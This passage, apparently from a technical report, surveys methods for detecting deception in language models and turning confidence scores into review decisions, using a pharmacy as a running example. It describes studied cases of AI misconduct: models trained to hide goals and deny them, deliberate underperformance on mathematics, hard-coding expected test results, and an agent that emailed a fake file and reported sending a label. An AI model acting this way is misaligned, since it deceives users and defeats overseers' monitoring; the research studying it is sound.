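A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may only have learned a reflex, just as a stick insect fools its predators without planning to. One way to test for planning is to change what the model can infer about Alice's beliefs and see whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

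Role-play causes a different problem, because a model that says something false in character isn't necessarily lying. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model plays a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the false answer the prompt encouraged, but added stage directions about its posture and expression, so it was probably writing fiction rather than trying to deceive the user.

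A prompt can also change what a model represents as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, it kept saying that it was Qwen under most questioning. If Gemini had accepted the claim, its answers were false but not lies.

Researchers can avoid the question of intent by looking for known falsehoods instead, but they still need evidence of what the model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence: the conversation contains the truth, for example in an error message; the model gives a different answer when the researchers remove some pressure or incentive; or the model's training required it to learn the fact. They call a falsehood contextual if the transcript alone exposes it, and introspective if labelling it requires knowledge of the model. The pharmacy system's false report would be contextual if the transcript included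 the failed lookup.

### Training a probe on honest and dishonest instructions

Most deception probes follow a recipe that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published in 2025. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe it in detail:

1. Take a simple statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Insert it as the model's reply to an instruction to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world.
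3. Insert the same statement after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive person.
4. Save the hidden states for the statement, leaving out its last five tokens so that the probe can't learn whether the claim turned out to be true.
5. Fit a logistic regression that predicts which instruction came first.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes for Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, the statements, the layer and the choice of tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, while the layer explained 2.7%. They then tested different wordings on ten deception datasets, where the original wording averaged 0.689 and the best single alternative averaged 0.721.

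Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. On one MASK dataset, the original wording scored 0.374, worse than guessing, while instructions about lying under pressure scored 0.697. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organisations should match their probes to the kind of deception they expect. But they chose these probes from 23 candidates after seeing the results, so some of the gain is luck. They report that matching in advance also helped on synthetic data, where they knew the type of deception. An assessor looking for an unknown hidden aim wouldn't know which probe to choose.

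### A lie, an instruction to lie, or a style of writing?

The labels in this recipe record whether the model was told to lie, not whether it lied, so a probe could succeed by recognising the instruction. Kumar's results suggest that this happens. In 29% to 41% of the examples that Kumar labelled deceptive, the model had been told to lie but answered correctly. A probe that detected lies should have classified these correct answers as honest, but on the largest model, with 27 billion weights, the probe's AUROC was 0.998 for them and 1.000 for the successful lies.

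Natarajan and colleagues believe that such probes detect an intent to deceive. Kumar's result is compatible with this, since a model could intend to lie and fail, but it fits recognition of the prompt equally well. The distinction matters to the pharmacy because it wrote its own system prompt and already knows it contains no instruction to lie.

Kumar also asked the models to answer in eight styles, including pirate and robot. The average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-weight model and 0.485 for the 27-billion-weight one. Kumar then trained a new probe for the larger model on examples that included four of the styles, and it scored 0.983 on the other four. Kumar concludes that the failure came from narrow training data.

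However, the new experiment also used a different layer, where a probe without style training already scored 0.921 on the same four styles. Most of the recovery therefore seems to have come from changing the layer, and style training added only 0.062. A developer can't assume that a probe with a near-perfect score on ordinary text will stay accurate when the tone changes, or that varied training data alone will fix the problem.

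### Probes on unfamiliar kinds of lie

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) tests detectors on lies that differ in their subject and in the model's reason for telling them. In many settings, the detectors performed close to chance. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) used four of the Liars' Bench datasets to test whether better probes or deeper layers would help. The table below gives the AUROCs of a linear probe on Mistral Small 3.1, a model with 24 billion weights. The last column gives the score of a probe trained on half of the same dataset, using the model's hidden states after a follow-up question.

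| Lie | Probe, a fifth of the way through the network | Probe, two thirds of the way through | Probe trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity, on instruction | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

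Across the four datasets and two depths, six types of probe averaged between 0.41 and 0.48. Probes trained on the same dataset they were tested on averaged 0.93, so the hidden states do differ between lies and honest answers, though that difference needn't be dishonesty. In the last dataset, every lie is a denial, so a probe could do well there by recognising denials. The general probe's score of 0.13 means it usually rated lies as more honest than truthful answers, perhaps because a denial resembles an ordinary cautious refusal.

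Some labels are also doubtful. Smith and colleagues examined an earlier version of the hazardous multiple-choice questions and found that Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so on purpose. These responses are poor examples of deception because the model disclosed that its answer was false. Kretschmar and colleagues have since revised the dataset.

### Models trained to keep a secret

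Researchers also test probes on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular fault. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, argue in *Did you lie?* that many of these models may not be lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green might come to represent it as green, or might only learn to produce the sentence. They surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence, in most of them, that the models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

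They therefore trained 13 models of their own from two Qwen models with 27 billion weights, and used the models' written reasoning to check their beliefs. One model believes that the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form of the verb. In 78% of the new situations tested, the version based on Qwen 3.6 acted on the gender it had been taught.

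The researchers compared four detectors on these models and on ordinary Qwen models prompted to lie. The scores below are medians. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest answers it clears, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
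| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Token probabilities on unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

The fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies. But it had an advantage, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only cases where the reasoning revealed the belief.

The Apollo probe still ranked many lies above honest responses, with an AUROC of 0.75. Its balanced accuracy was close to guessing because the researchers had set its threshold on ordinary chat, and that threshold didn't suit these models. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported catching at least 96% of lies at a 1% false positive rate, but Cooney and colleagues found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%. Cooney and colleagues conclude that probes may still contribute to a wider audit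 but can't support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with 95% confidence.

Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues got better results on seven of the same types of model and one they trained themselves. They built a dataset of 163,016 transcripts labelled for contextual falsehoods and trained probes that can read many layers and tokens at once. The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with a secret about gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately does badly at mathematics. The pharmacy might see worse results, because AUROC doesn't measure performance at a particular threshold and, of the lies, the test kept only those that a monitor of the written reasoning had flagged.

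The probe's median AUROC over the eight models was 0.908. Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried the much simpler method of asking the model "Did you respond truthfully?" and comparing the probabilities of the replies "No" and "Yes". Its median AUROC was 0.913. In this test, an assessor with grey-box access could have done about as well as one with access to the hidden states.

The model that Hollinsworth and colleagues trained shows a limit of the whole approach. It steers enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, but behaves normally with free-tier customers. When it denied this goal to enterprise customers, the probe separated the lies from honest denials with an AUROC of 0.997. When it gave the same denial to free-tier customers, the probe caught 2% of cases at a 2% false positive rate. The researchers suggest that the model doesn't represent itself as having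 the goal when it deals with free-tier customers. If so, the denial to those customers wasn't a lie, and the probe was right not to flag it. But an assessor who tested only the free tier would have missed the goal, whether they used the probe or a behavioural test.

### Checking what agents do and report

Hollinsworth and colleagues also used their probes to monitor agents. In SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated office and coding environments, some agents had instructions to carry out a hidden side task as well as the user's task. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that monitored only the agents' actions. The difference was larger at a strict threshold. At a 1% false positive rate, one probe caught at least 25 percentage points more of the largest Qwen agent's steps after the side task began than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open-weight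 model, did.

The side task came from an instruction, so these probes may also have detected that instruction. That can't be the whole explanation, because steps before the agent started its side task counted as harmless, and a probe that responded only to the instruction would have flagged those steps too.

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied agents that nobody had told to lie. They gave nine models everyday tasks, such as returning purchases and tidying an inbox, and added pressures such as a failing tool or a conflicting order from a manager. In one case, an agent couldn't forward a return label because the attachment was unreadable. It created a text file with the original filename, emailed it, and reported that it had sent the printable label.

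A language model compared each agent's report with the record of what the agent had seen and done. Excluding runs without a clear verdict, it classified 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs as deceptive, 1.7% of GPT-6 Astra's and none of Claude Opus 5's. The labels describe the reports, not the agents' intent, so some "deceptive" runs may be careless mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues then trained probes to find these reports. For falsification, meaning an explicit claim that the record contradicts, the probe's AUROC was 0.979. That sounds close to perfect, but the probe caught far fewer cases at strict thresholds:

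| False positive rate, per turn | Falsifying runs caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% (7 of 37) |
| 2% | 56.8% (21 of 37) |
| 5% | 100% (37 of 37) |

With only 37 positive runs, the true detection rate at the 2% threshold could plausibly be from about 40% to 70%. The false positive rate is per turn, and the benchmark's runs averaged 16 turns. If false alarms were independent, a 2% rate per turn would mean that about 28% of honest runs were flagged at least once.

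Zhang and colleagues recorded the hidden states of GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open-weight model, while it replayed transcripts that Gemini agents had produced. The results show that the hidden states of a model reading a transcript help to reveal when a report contradicts the record, but they can't show whether Gemini represented its own reports as false. The method could still be useful to a pharmacy that buys its system over the internet, which could replay the transcripts through an open model if its supplier provided the full record of tool calls.

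None of these experiments put deliberate pressure on the probes, which can weaken them.

### Searching for an unknown behaviour

To use any of these probes, someone must decide in advance what to look for, but an auditor searching for hidden aims doesn't know this at the start. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to measure how well different tools help with such a search. Each model has one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers implanted each behaviour in some models through example conversations and in others through documents describing it, then used two methods to train the models not to confess.

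An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questions each model and finally makes ten guesses about its behaviour. The audit succeeds if any of the ten is right, which is a generous rule. The agent made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools. These are some of the success rates:

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
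| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's reply for it, with prompts from a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Shifting hidden states towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

The agent did best with black-box tools. White-box tools helped with some models, especially those that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On those models, the agent's average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with white-box tools. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools than with chat alone.

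Part of the problem was that the agent used the evidence badly. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder picked out features related to the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. When models were shifted towards honesty, they often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating those faults. A more capable investigator might get more from the same tools, so AuditBench measures how well a tool and agent work together, not how much information the hidden states contain.

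Later tools have narrowed the gap. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports success rates of 83% to 91% with an improved way of shifting hidden states towards honesty, but only for models trained on documents, where the best black-box tool had already reached 83% to 87%. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains a small set of added weights so that a model reports what it has learned. The agent succeeded 59% of the time with this tool, compared with 53% for the next-best method in the same paper. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best black-box tool, so its lead over black-box tools may be very small.

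Internal evidence may be more useful when a model's explanations are misleading or absent. *Pando* (2026) controls whether a model's explanations are faithful, misleading or absent, and measures how well each method predicts the model's behaviour. Asking the model worked at least as well as any white-box method when its explanations were faithful, but gradient-based methods did better when they were misleading or absent. However, AuditBench's white-box tools did worst on the models with the strongest training against confession. *Pando* gives each method the same questions and answers, whereas AuditBench's agent also has to come up with the right question.

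### How well do implanted behaviours stand in for real ones?

The way researchers implant a behaviour strongly affects how easy it is to find. Averaged over all the tools in AuditBench, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how readily a model states its planted bias and how often a black-box audit finds it. A high success rate may therefore show only that the researchers trained models that readily disclose their planted behaviours.

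Implanted behaviours could be easier or harder to find than ones that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's representations, whereas a fault from ordinary training might be more diffuse. But implanted behaviours could also be harder to find, because a probe for lies would fail on a model that had learned only a reflex. Cooney and colleagues add that their models learned from transcripts of a model following a prompt, so these models may still resemble a model under instruction. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) says it is unclear whether a tool that helps with implanted behaviours will help with natural ones.

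Hollinsworth and colleagues offer a partial answer, because one of their tests uses a behaviour they didn't implant. Some models developed in China make false statements about politically sensitive subjects. On 90 questions about these subjects, every probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 for all but the smallest of the six models tested.

This shows that probes can work on falsehoods that came from a developer's own training. It is weaker evidence that they detect what the model believes, because the false and truthful answers differed in content, so a probe could have recognised the official position from the text alone. The test also left out every answer that the judge found only partly false. A harder test would use identical statements from models with different beliefs, as in the experiment on denied goals, but with beliefs that no researcher had implanted.

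## How does a confidence score become a decision?

When the model suggests a dose, the pharmacist can act on it or spend time checking it. A confidence score helps her choose only if she also has some idea of how much harm a wrong dose would do and how long a check would take.

### The rule for one answer

Let $p$ be the probability that the answer is right, $L$ the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and $c$ the cost of a review. Acting without a review has an expected loss of $(1-p)L$. If a review catches every error, she should review the answer when

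$$(1-p)L > c, \quad\text{that is, when } p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

With a loss of 1,000 and a review cost of 20, she should review every answer with a confidence below 0.98. At 0.97, the expected loss is 30, so a review saves 10 on average, but at 0.99 the expected loss is only 10, half the cost of a review.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) traces this rule to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on classifiers that may decline to answer. The threshold depends on the costs and the reviewer, not on the model, so a better model changes how many answers pass but not the confidence they need. If the pharmacist misses one error in five, a review removes only 80% of the expected loss, and the threshold falls to 0.975. Methods known as learning to defer compare the model's expected loss on each case with the reviewer's, so they may not send a very uncertain answer for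 review if the reviewer would probably do no better.

In other settings, the cost of caution arises only when the caution was unnecessary. A triage nurse who refers a patient to a specialist pays little for a referral the patient needed. She should refer when the probability $q$ that the patient needs it satisfies

$$q > \frac{\text{cost of an unnecessary referral}}{\text{cost of an unnecessary referral} + \text{cost of a missed one}}$$

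If a missed referral is ten times as bad as an unnecessary one, the threshold for referring is 1/11, or 0.09. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) varied the relative weight of the two errors to set thresholds from 0.09 to 0.91, then inferred the thresholds models actually used from their decisions. Capable models followed the thresholds they were given. With reasoning disabled, models' thresholds generally stayed in a narrow, low range, so they kept referring readily even when the prompt gave unnecessary referrals a high weight.

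All of these rules need correct probabilities. Suppose the model assigns a confidence of 0.98 to a large group of answers, but only 90% of them are right. Following her rule, the pharmacist accepts these answers. For every 1,000, she accepts 100 wrong answers, for a total loss of 100,000, compared with 20,000 for reviewing them all. If she has enough checked answers, she can relabel 0.98 as 0.90 and review the whole group. Confirming that some higher score means 98% accuracy takes more work, because she would need about 150 checked answers with that score, all of them correct.

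### Answering only some of the questions

In selective prediction, the system applies the same confidence threshold to every question, answering when its confidence passes the threshold and abstaining otherwise. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. A risk–coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold varies.

Suppose the model answers 1,000 dose questions and gets 50 wrong. The pharmacist sorts the answers by confidence, accepts the most confident ones and reviews the rest, with the same costs as before:

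| Coverage | Errors accepted | Risk | Loss from errors plus cost of reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50 | 5% | 50,000 |
| 80% | 16 | 2% | 20,000 |
| 50% | 4 | 0.8% | 14,000 |
| 20% | 1 | 0.5% | 17,000 |
| 0% | 0 | none | 20,000 |

Of these five options, 50% coverage costs least. She shouldn't stop at 80%, even though the risk there equals the break-even error rate of 2%, because that risk is an average. The 300 least confident answers accepted at 80% coverage contain 12 errors, an error rate of 4%, so reviewing them saves money. The next 300 contain only three errors, an error rate of 1%, so reviewing them would cost more than it saves.

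Like AUROC, the curve depends only on the order of the scores, so recalibration that preserves the order can't improve it. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026) gives an example with Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions. Rescaling the model's confidence cut the calibration error from 0.046 to 0.013 but left the area under the risk–coverage curve, where lower is better, at 0.523. A method with a much worse calibration error, 0.242, had the best area, 0.400. The paper also lists different AUROCs before and after the rescaling, which should not happen if the order stayed the same. The pharmacist needs well-ordered scores to avoid wasting reviews, and calibrated scores to know where to stop reviewing.

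### Deciding claim by claim

A single score is less useful for a long answer. Suppose an answer about a drug makes four claims, with calibrated confidences of 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 and 0.83. The average is 0.95, so the pharmacist would review the whole answer. With a score for each claim, she can review only the fourth. She can also assign a different loss to an error in each claim, because a wrong dose does more harm than a wrong tablet colour.

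Abbasli and colleagues built a system that produces such scores without access to a model's internals. GPT-4o-mini splits the answer into claims of at most 15 words. The software then combines two signals for each claim $i$:

$$\text{confidence}_i = \alpha \times \text{frequency}_i + (1-\alpha) \times \text{verification}_i$$

Frequency is the share of sampled answers that contain the claim, and verification is a score from a separate check of the claim. The weight $\alpha$ and the final recalibration are fitted on held-out answers. The process takes about six model calls per question.

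On trivia, GPT-4o's calibration error fell from 0.090 with a plain baseline to 0.006. The paper reports that the method improved on the uncalibrated baselines for every model, but its results table shows this for only two of the five models with figures. Llama 3.1 8B's error rose from 0.046 to 0.200. GPT-4o's AUROC fell from 0.765 to 0.623, so its claim scores were well calibrated but worse at separating correct claims from incorrect ones.

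On questions built around false premises and popular misconceptions, the method's calibration error for GPT-4o was 0.412, compared with 0.118 for simple rescaling of the whole answer's score. GPT-4o stated the false claims fluently and confidently, so those claims received high scores. A method that cross-examined the model for contradictions had a lower error, 0.112, but took about ten calls. Abbasli and colleagues conclude that confidence alone isn't enough for such questions and that the system needs outside evidence or an active check.

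### Sets of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction avoids the need for calibrated probabilities. Instead of one answer with a score, it gives a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate. The split version, which keeps the calibration cases separate from the training data, works as follows for multiple-choice questions and a 10% error target:

1. Collect 99 questions with known answers, of the same kind as the questions the system will face.
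2. Give each question a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right option. A high score means the right answer looked unlikely to the model.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. In general, with $n$ cases and an error target $\alpha$, the rank is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up.
4. For a new question, calculate 1 minus the probability of every option, and keep each option whose result is no higher than the threshold.

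Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.85. A new question is about a starting dose, and the model assigns probabilities of 0.55 to 5 mg, 0.28 to 10 mg, 0.12 to 20 mg and 0.05 to 50 mg. Subtracting each probability from 1 gives scores of 0.45, 0.72, 0.88 and 0.95. Only the first two are below 0.85, so the prediction set contains 5 mg and 10 mg.

If the new question and the other 99 are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the score of the new question's right option is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 90% chance of ranking in the first 90, in which case the set contains the right option. This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, although poor probabilities make the sets larger and less useful.

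The 90% is an average over possible calibration samples as well as over questions. With 99 calibration cases, a particular threshold's coverage typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. (Coverage here means the share of sets that contain the right answer, not the share of questions answered.) A pharmacist who wants a 2% error target needs at least 49 calibration cases, and with exactly 49, the threshold is the largest score among them.

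Even when the overall rate is 90%, the rate can differ widely between groups, as it can with average accuracy. If half the questions are easy and half are hard, a single threshold might produce sets that contain the right answer for 98% of easy questions and 82% of hard ones. The pharmacy can calibrate the two groups separately if its software can tell them apart in advance, but it needs enough checked cases for each, and the sets for hard questions will grow.

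A similar mistake is to treat a set with only one option as 90% certain. Among 100 questions, 60 might produce single-option sets, nine of them wrong, while the other 40 produce larger sets, one of which misses the right answer. Overall, 90% of the sets contain the right answer, but only 85% of the single-option sets do, and the pharmacist is most likely to act on those without checking.

Some errors are matters of degree. Conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2022, limits the average size of a loss instead of the rate of misses. Suppose software lists possible drug interactions, and the loss is the share of a patient's real interactions that the list omits. Lowering the software's threshold makes the list longer and the loss smaller. With $n$ calibration patients and losses between 0 and 1, the method picks the highest threshold for which

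$$\frac{n \times \text{average loss} + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

With 99 patients in the calibration data and a target of 5%, their average loss must be at most 4.04%. The limit is below 5% because the next patient could have the worst possible loss, 1. Like the guarantee for the sets, this one holds on average across patients, not for each patient.

### Conformal filtering of free text

A free-text answer has no fixed list of options, so researchers use the method to remove claims instead. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this on models that receive reference material along with the question. The software splits each calibration answer into claims, and a scoring model rates how well the reference supports each one. The software then finds each answer's lowest threshold above which every claim is true. If an answer has a true claim at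 0.9, a false one at 0.7 and a true one at 0.6, that threshold is 0.7. With 99 calibration answers and a 10% error target, the software again takes the 90th smallest threshold and keeps only the claims in a new answer that score above it. At least 90% of the filtered answers should then contain no false claims.

A filter can remove every false claim by emptying the answer. Chen and colleagues found that filters with strict targets deleted so many true claims that many answers became empty or uninformative. A filter also can't add a necessary warning that the original answer left out. As scorers, small models that check whether one text supports another often matched or beat large language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

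The guarantee also depends on the calibration cases resembling the new ones. When Chen and colleagues calibrated the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and used it on answers from Qwen3-4B, the share of fully true answers fell below the target, especially on mathematics. The share fell sharply when they replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones. Adding false claims to the calibration data brought it back to the target only when they added enough, and the filter then produced many more empty answers. This fix is therefore unreliable for anyone who doesn't know how often such claims will occur in use.

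Calibration can become unreliable even when the questions stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) kept the tasks fixed but varied the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of tokens is, and quantization, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory. Across eight small models and four datasets, these changes shifted the scores so much that tests using the same settings for calibration and evaluation substantially overstated reliability. If the pharmacy's supplier switches to a cheaper way of running the same model, the pharmacy should recalibrate.

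### When harm is rare

A detector that monitors an agent's actions has a problem that the dose questions didn't, because nearly everything it sees is harmless. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A detector catches 57% of harmful actions at a 2% false positive rate. It catches 57, but it also flags 2% of the 99,900 harmless actions, which is 1,998 false alarms. Only 57 of its 2,055 alarms are real, or 2.8%. This share is the detector's precision:

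$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \times \text{TPR}}{\pi \times \text{TPR} + (1-\pi) \times \text{FPR}}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of actions that are harmful, TPR is the share of harmful actions the detector catches, and FPR is the false positive rate. If half of all actions were harmful, the same detector would have a precision of 97%. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's quality while forgetting how rare harm is.

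A detector with low precision can still be useful. With the pharmacy's costs, an alarm is worth reviewing if it has more than a 2% chance of being real, and the example's 2.8% is just above that. The example's detection rate comes from a probe that Zhang and colleagues trained to detect false reports, which had an AUROC of 0.979. The table applies three of that probe's thresholds to the same 100,000 actions. These figures are only illustrative, because Zhang and colleagues measured detection per run and false positives per turn.

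| False positive rate | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Cost of reviews | Loss avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19 | 999 | 20,360 | 19,000 | −1,360 |
| 2% | 57 | 1,998 | 41,100 | 57,000 | 15,900 |
| 5% | 100 | 4,995 | 101,900 | 100,000 | −1,900 |

The detector saves money at one of the three thresholds and loses money at the other two. AUROC can't show which threshold to choose, because it summarises the ranking over all thresholds and doesn't include costs or how common harm is, both of which affect the best choice. If reviews cost 30 each, none of the three thresholds is worthwhile. The calculation also assumes that the pharmacist examines the real alarm as carefully after 35 false ones as she would if it came first.

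Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured this effect on agents that follow instructions an attacker has planted in the material they read. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. With its threshold set to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data, its precision was 0.076 when 2% of sessions were attacks, or about 12 false alarms for each attack it caught. Changing only the mix of harmless sessions moved the precision between 0.039 and 0.117, because some harmless sessions look much more like attacks than others. In the 11 earlier evaluations they examined, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases, so precision in those tests would be far higher than a security team would see in practice.

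*PreAct-Bench* (2026) sets a minimum standard for monitors that try to predict a model's unethical actions before they happen. To count as informative, a monitor should miss at most 25% of such actions and have a precision of at least 70% when 8% of cases are unethical. A monitor that misses exactly 25% would need a false positive rate below about 2.8% to reach that precision. None of the models tested met both conditions. The 8% comes from the rate of malicious user requests, which the paper acknowledges is only a proxy for how often models misbehave. If models misbehave less often than that, the precision requirement is harder to meet.

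When costs are hard to estimate, a team can fix the number of reviews instead. If it has time for 50 a day, it reviews the 50 runs with the highest risk scores. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, recommend using their detector to rank runs for review. It measures how far an agent's hidden states are from those in successful runs, in order to find silent failures, where the agent leaves a task unfinished but reports no error. The detector's AUROC was 0.787, compared with 0.716 for counting the steps in each run. But 596 of the 660 test runs were failures, so flagging every run would have had a precision of 90%, and the test is weak evidence of the detector's precision where failures are rare.

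### Errors over many steps

If an agent must complete 20 steps and has an independent 99% chance of success at each, it completes the whole task 82% of the time ($0.99^{20}$). Small overestimates also compound. If the agent assigns 99% confidence to each step but the true rate is 97%, multiplying its scores gives 82%, while the real success rate is 54%.

Steps are rarely independent, however. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes how an early error enters the agent's record of the task, where later steps treat it as fact. Lin and colleagues show with a coin toss that even perfect calibration at each step doesn't solve this. Suppose a task has two steps, each of which succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 0.5 is calibrated for both. Multiplying gives 0.25. If both steps succeed when the coin lands heads, the task succeeds half the time. If one needs heads and the other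 tails, it never succeeds. The correct product uses a different probability for each step:

$$P(\text{success}) = (1-\lambda_1)(1-\lambda_2)\cdots(1-\lambda_T)$$

Here $\lambda_t$ is the chance that step $t$ fails given that every earlier step succeeded. The formula assumes that one failed step ruins the task, so it doesn't fit an agent that retries failed searches.

Dependence between steps and overconfidence can push the estimate in opposite directions. When success at one step makes success at the next more likely, multiplying the steps' average success rates gives too low a figure, as Lin and colleagues found in ALFWorld, a simulated household where agents carry out tasks. In chains of linked questions, overconfidence at each step had a larger effect than dependence, and the product of the stated confidences was too high. Neither error is predictable enough for a standard correction.

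An alternative is to score the whole run. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) defines a run's uncertainty as the joint uncertainty of all its turns, which is the sum of each turn's uncertainty given the earlier ones. But this sum, like semantic entropy, can rise simply because several actions are equally good.

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, tested how well several kinds of score predict whether a completed run succeeded. They used five models and four sets of tasks, including customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. For the consistency scores, they ran each task three more times and compared the results. The table takes the best score of each kind for each model and set of tasks, and averages those AUROCs:

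| Kind of score | Extra work per task | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the agent's actions | none | 0.628 |
| The model's assessment of its own run | one pass over the transcript | 0.691 |
| Agreement between final messages | three runs | 0.603 |
| Agreement between the types of action taken | three runs | 0.705 |
| A second model's judgment of whether runs had the same outcome | three runs, three judgments | 0.686 |

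These averages overstate how well every method performs, because they use the version of each that turned out best once the results were known. No kind of score was reliable across all models and tasks. For Qwen3.5-9B on the telecoms tasks, a score based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.725 with one way of combining the turns and 0.228 with another. For GPT-4o mini, abstaining on the runs with the lowest confidence on one such score worked well on the shop tasks, but on the telecoms tasks it left a lower success rate than abstaining at random. Such a score therefore needs testing on the specific agent and tasks before anyone sets a threshold on it.

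Repeating a run also requires a safe copy of the environment, because an agent can't issue the same real refund four times to see whether its actions agree. Bouchard and Chauhan calculated all their scores after the last action, so they did not test whether a score could be used to stop a run in time.

Confidence scores collected during a run have been less successful so far. Lin and colleagues asked agents for their confidence at checkpoints in runs of up to 50 steps. These scores did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over all checkpoints also hid overconfidence late in the runs, so a pharmacy should check calibration separately for early and late steps.

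Frequent checks during a run also multiply false alarms. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a probe that flags an agent's tool calls when they are about to leak information. With the false positive rate set at 5% per call, 59% of episodes had at least one flag. The share would have been 69% if the flags had been independent, but they clustered in the same episodes. Of the flagged calls, 24% were real leaks. The 5% rate is a good measure of the reviewer's workload if each flag sends one call to a reviewer, but if each flag halts the agent, the operator should set the threshold by the share of episodes it would halt.

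### When to intervene

Two runs with the same risk of failure can call for different decisions. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which an agent can easily undo, with emailing the wrong person, which it can't. They recommend estimating how much an intervention would help, a quantity called the intervention advantage:

$$A = E[\text{utility if someone intervenes now}] - E[\text{utility if the agent continues}]$$

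Suppose the pharmacy's agent has a 10% chance of having chosen the wrong patient. If it is about to reserve a box of tablets, an error would cost 30 to undo, so the expected loss is 3 and a review costing 20 isn't worthwhile. If it is about to send the tablets out, an error would cost 1,000, so the expected loss is 100 and the review is worthwhile. Once the patient has taken the tablets, the chance of error is still 10%, but a review can no longer prevent the harm. An accurate warning at the end of a run may therefore be less useful than a less accurate one just before the action.

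For the most serious actions, the pharmacy may do better to require approval every time than to rely on a score. If a wrong delivery could cause a loss of 1,000,000 and a review still costs 20, the agent may act alone only when its confidence is above 0.99998. Testing whether actions with that score are wrong less than once in 50,000 times would take about 150,000 independent cases with that score and no errors.

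## Do confidence scores and explanations help people rely on AI correctly?

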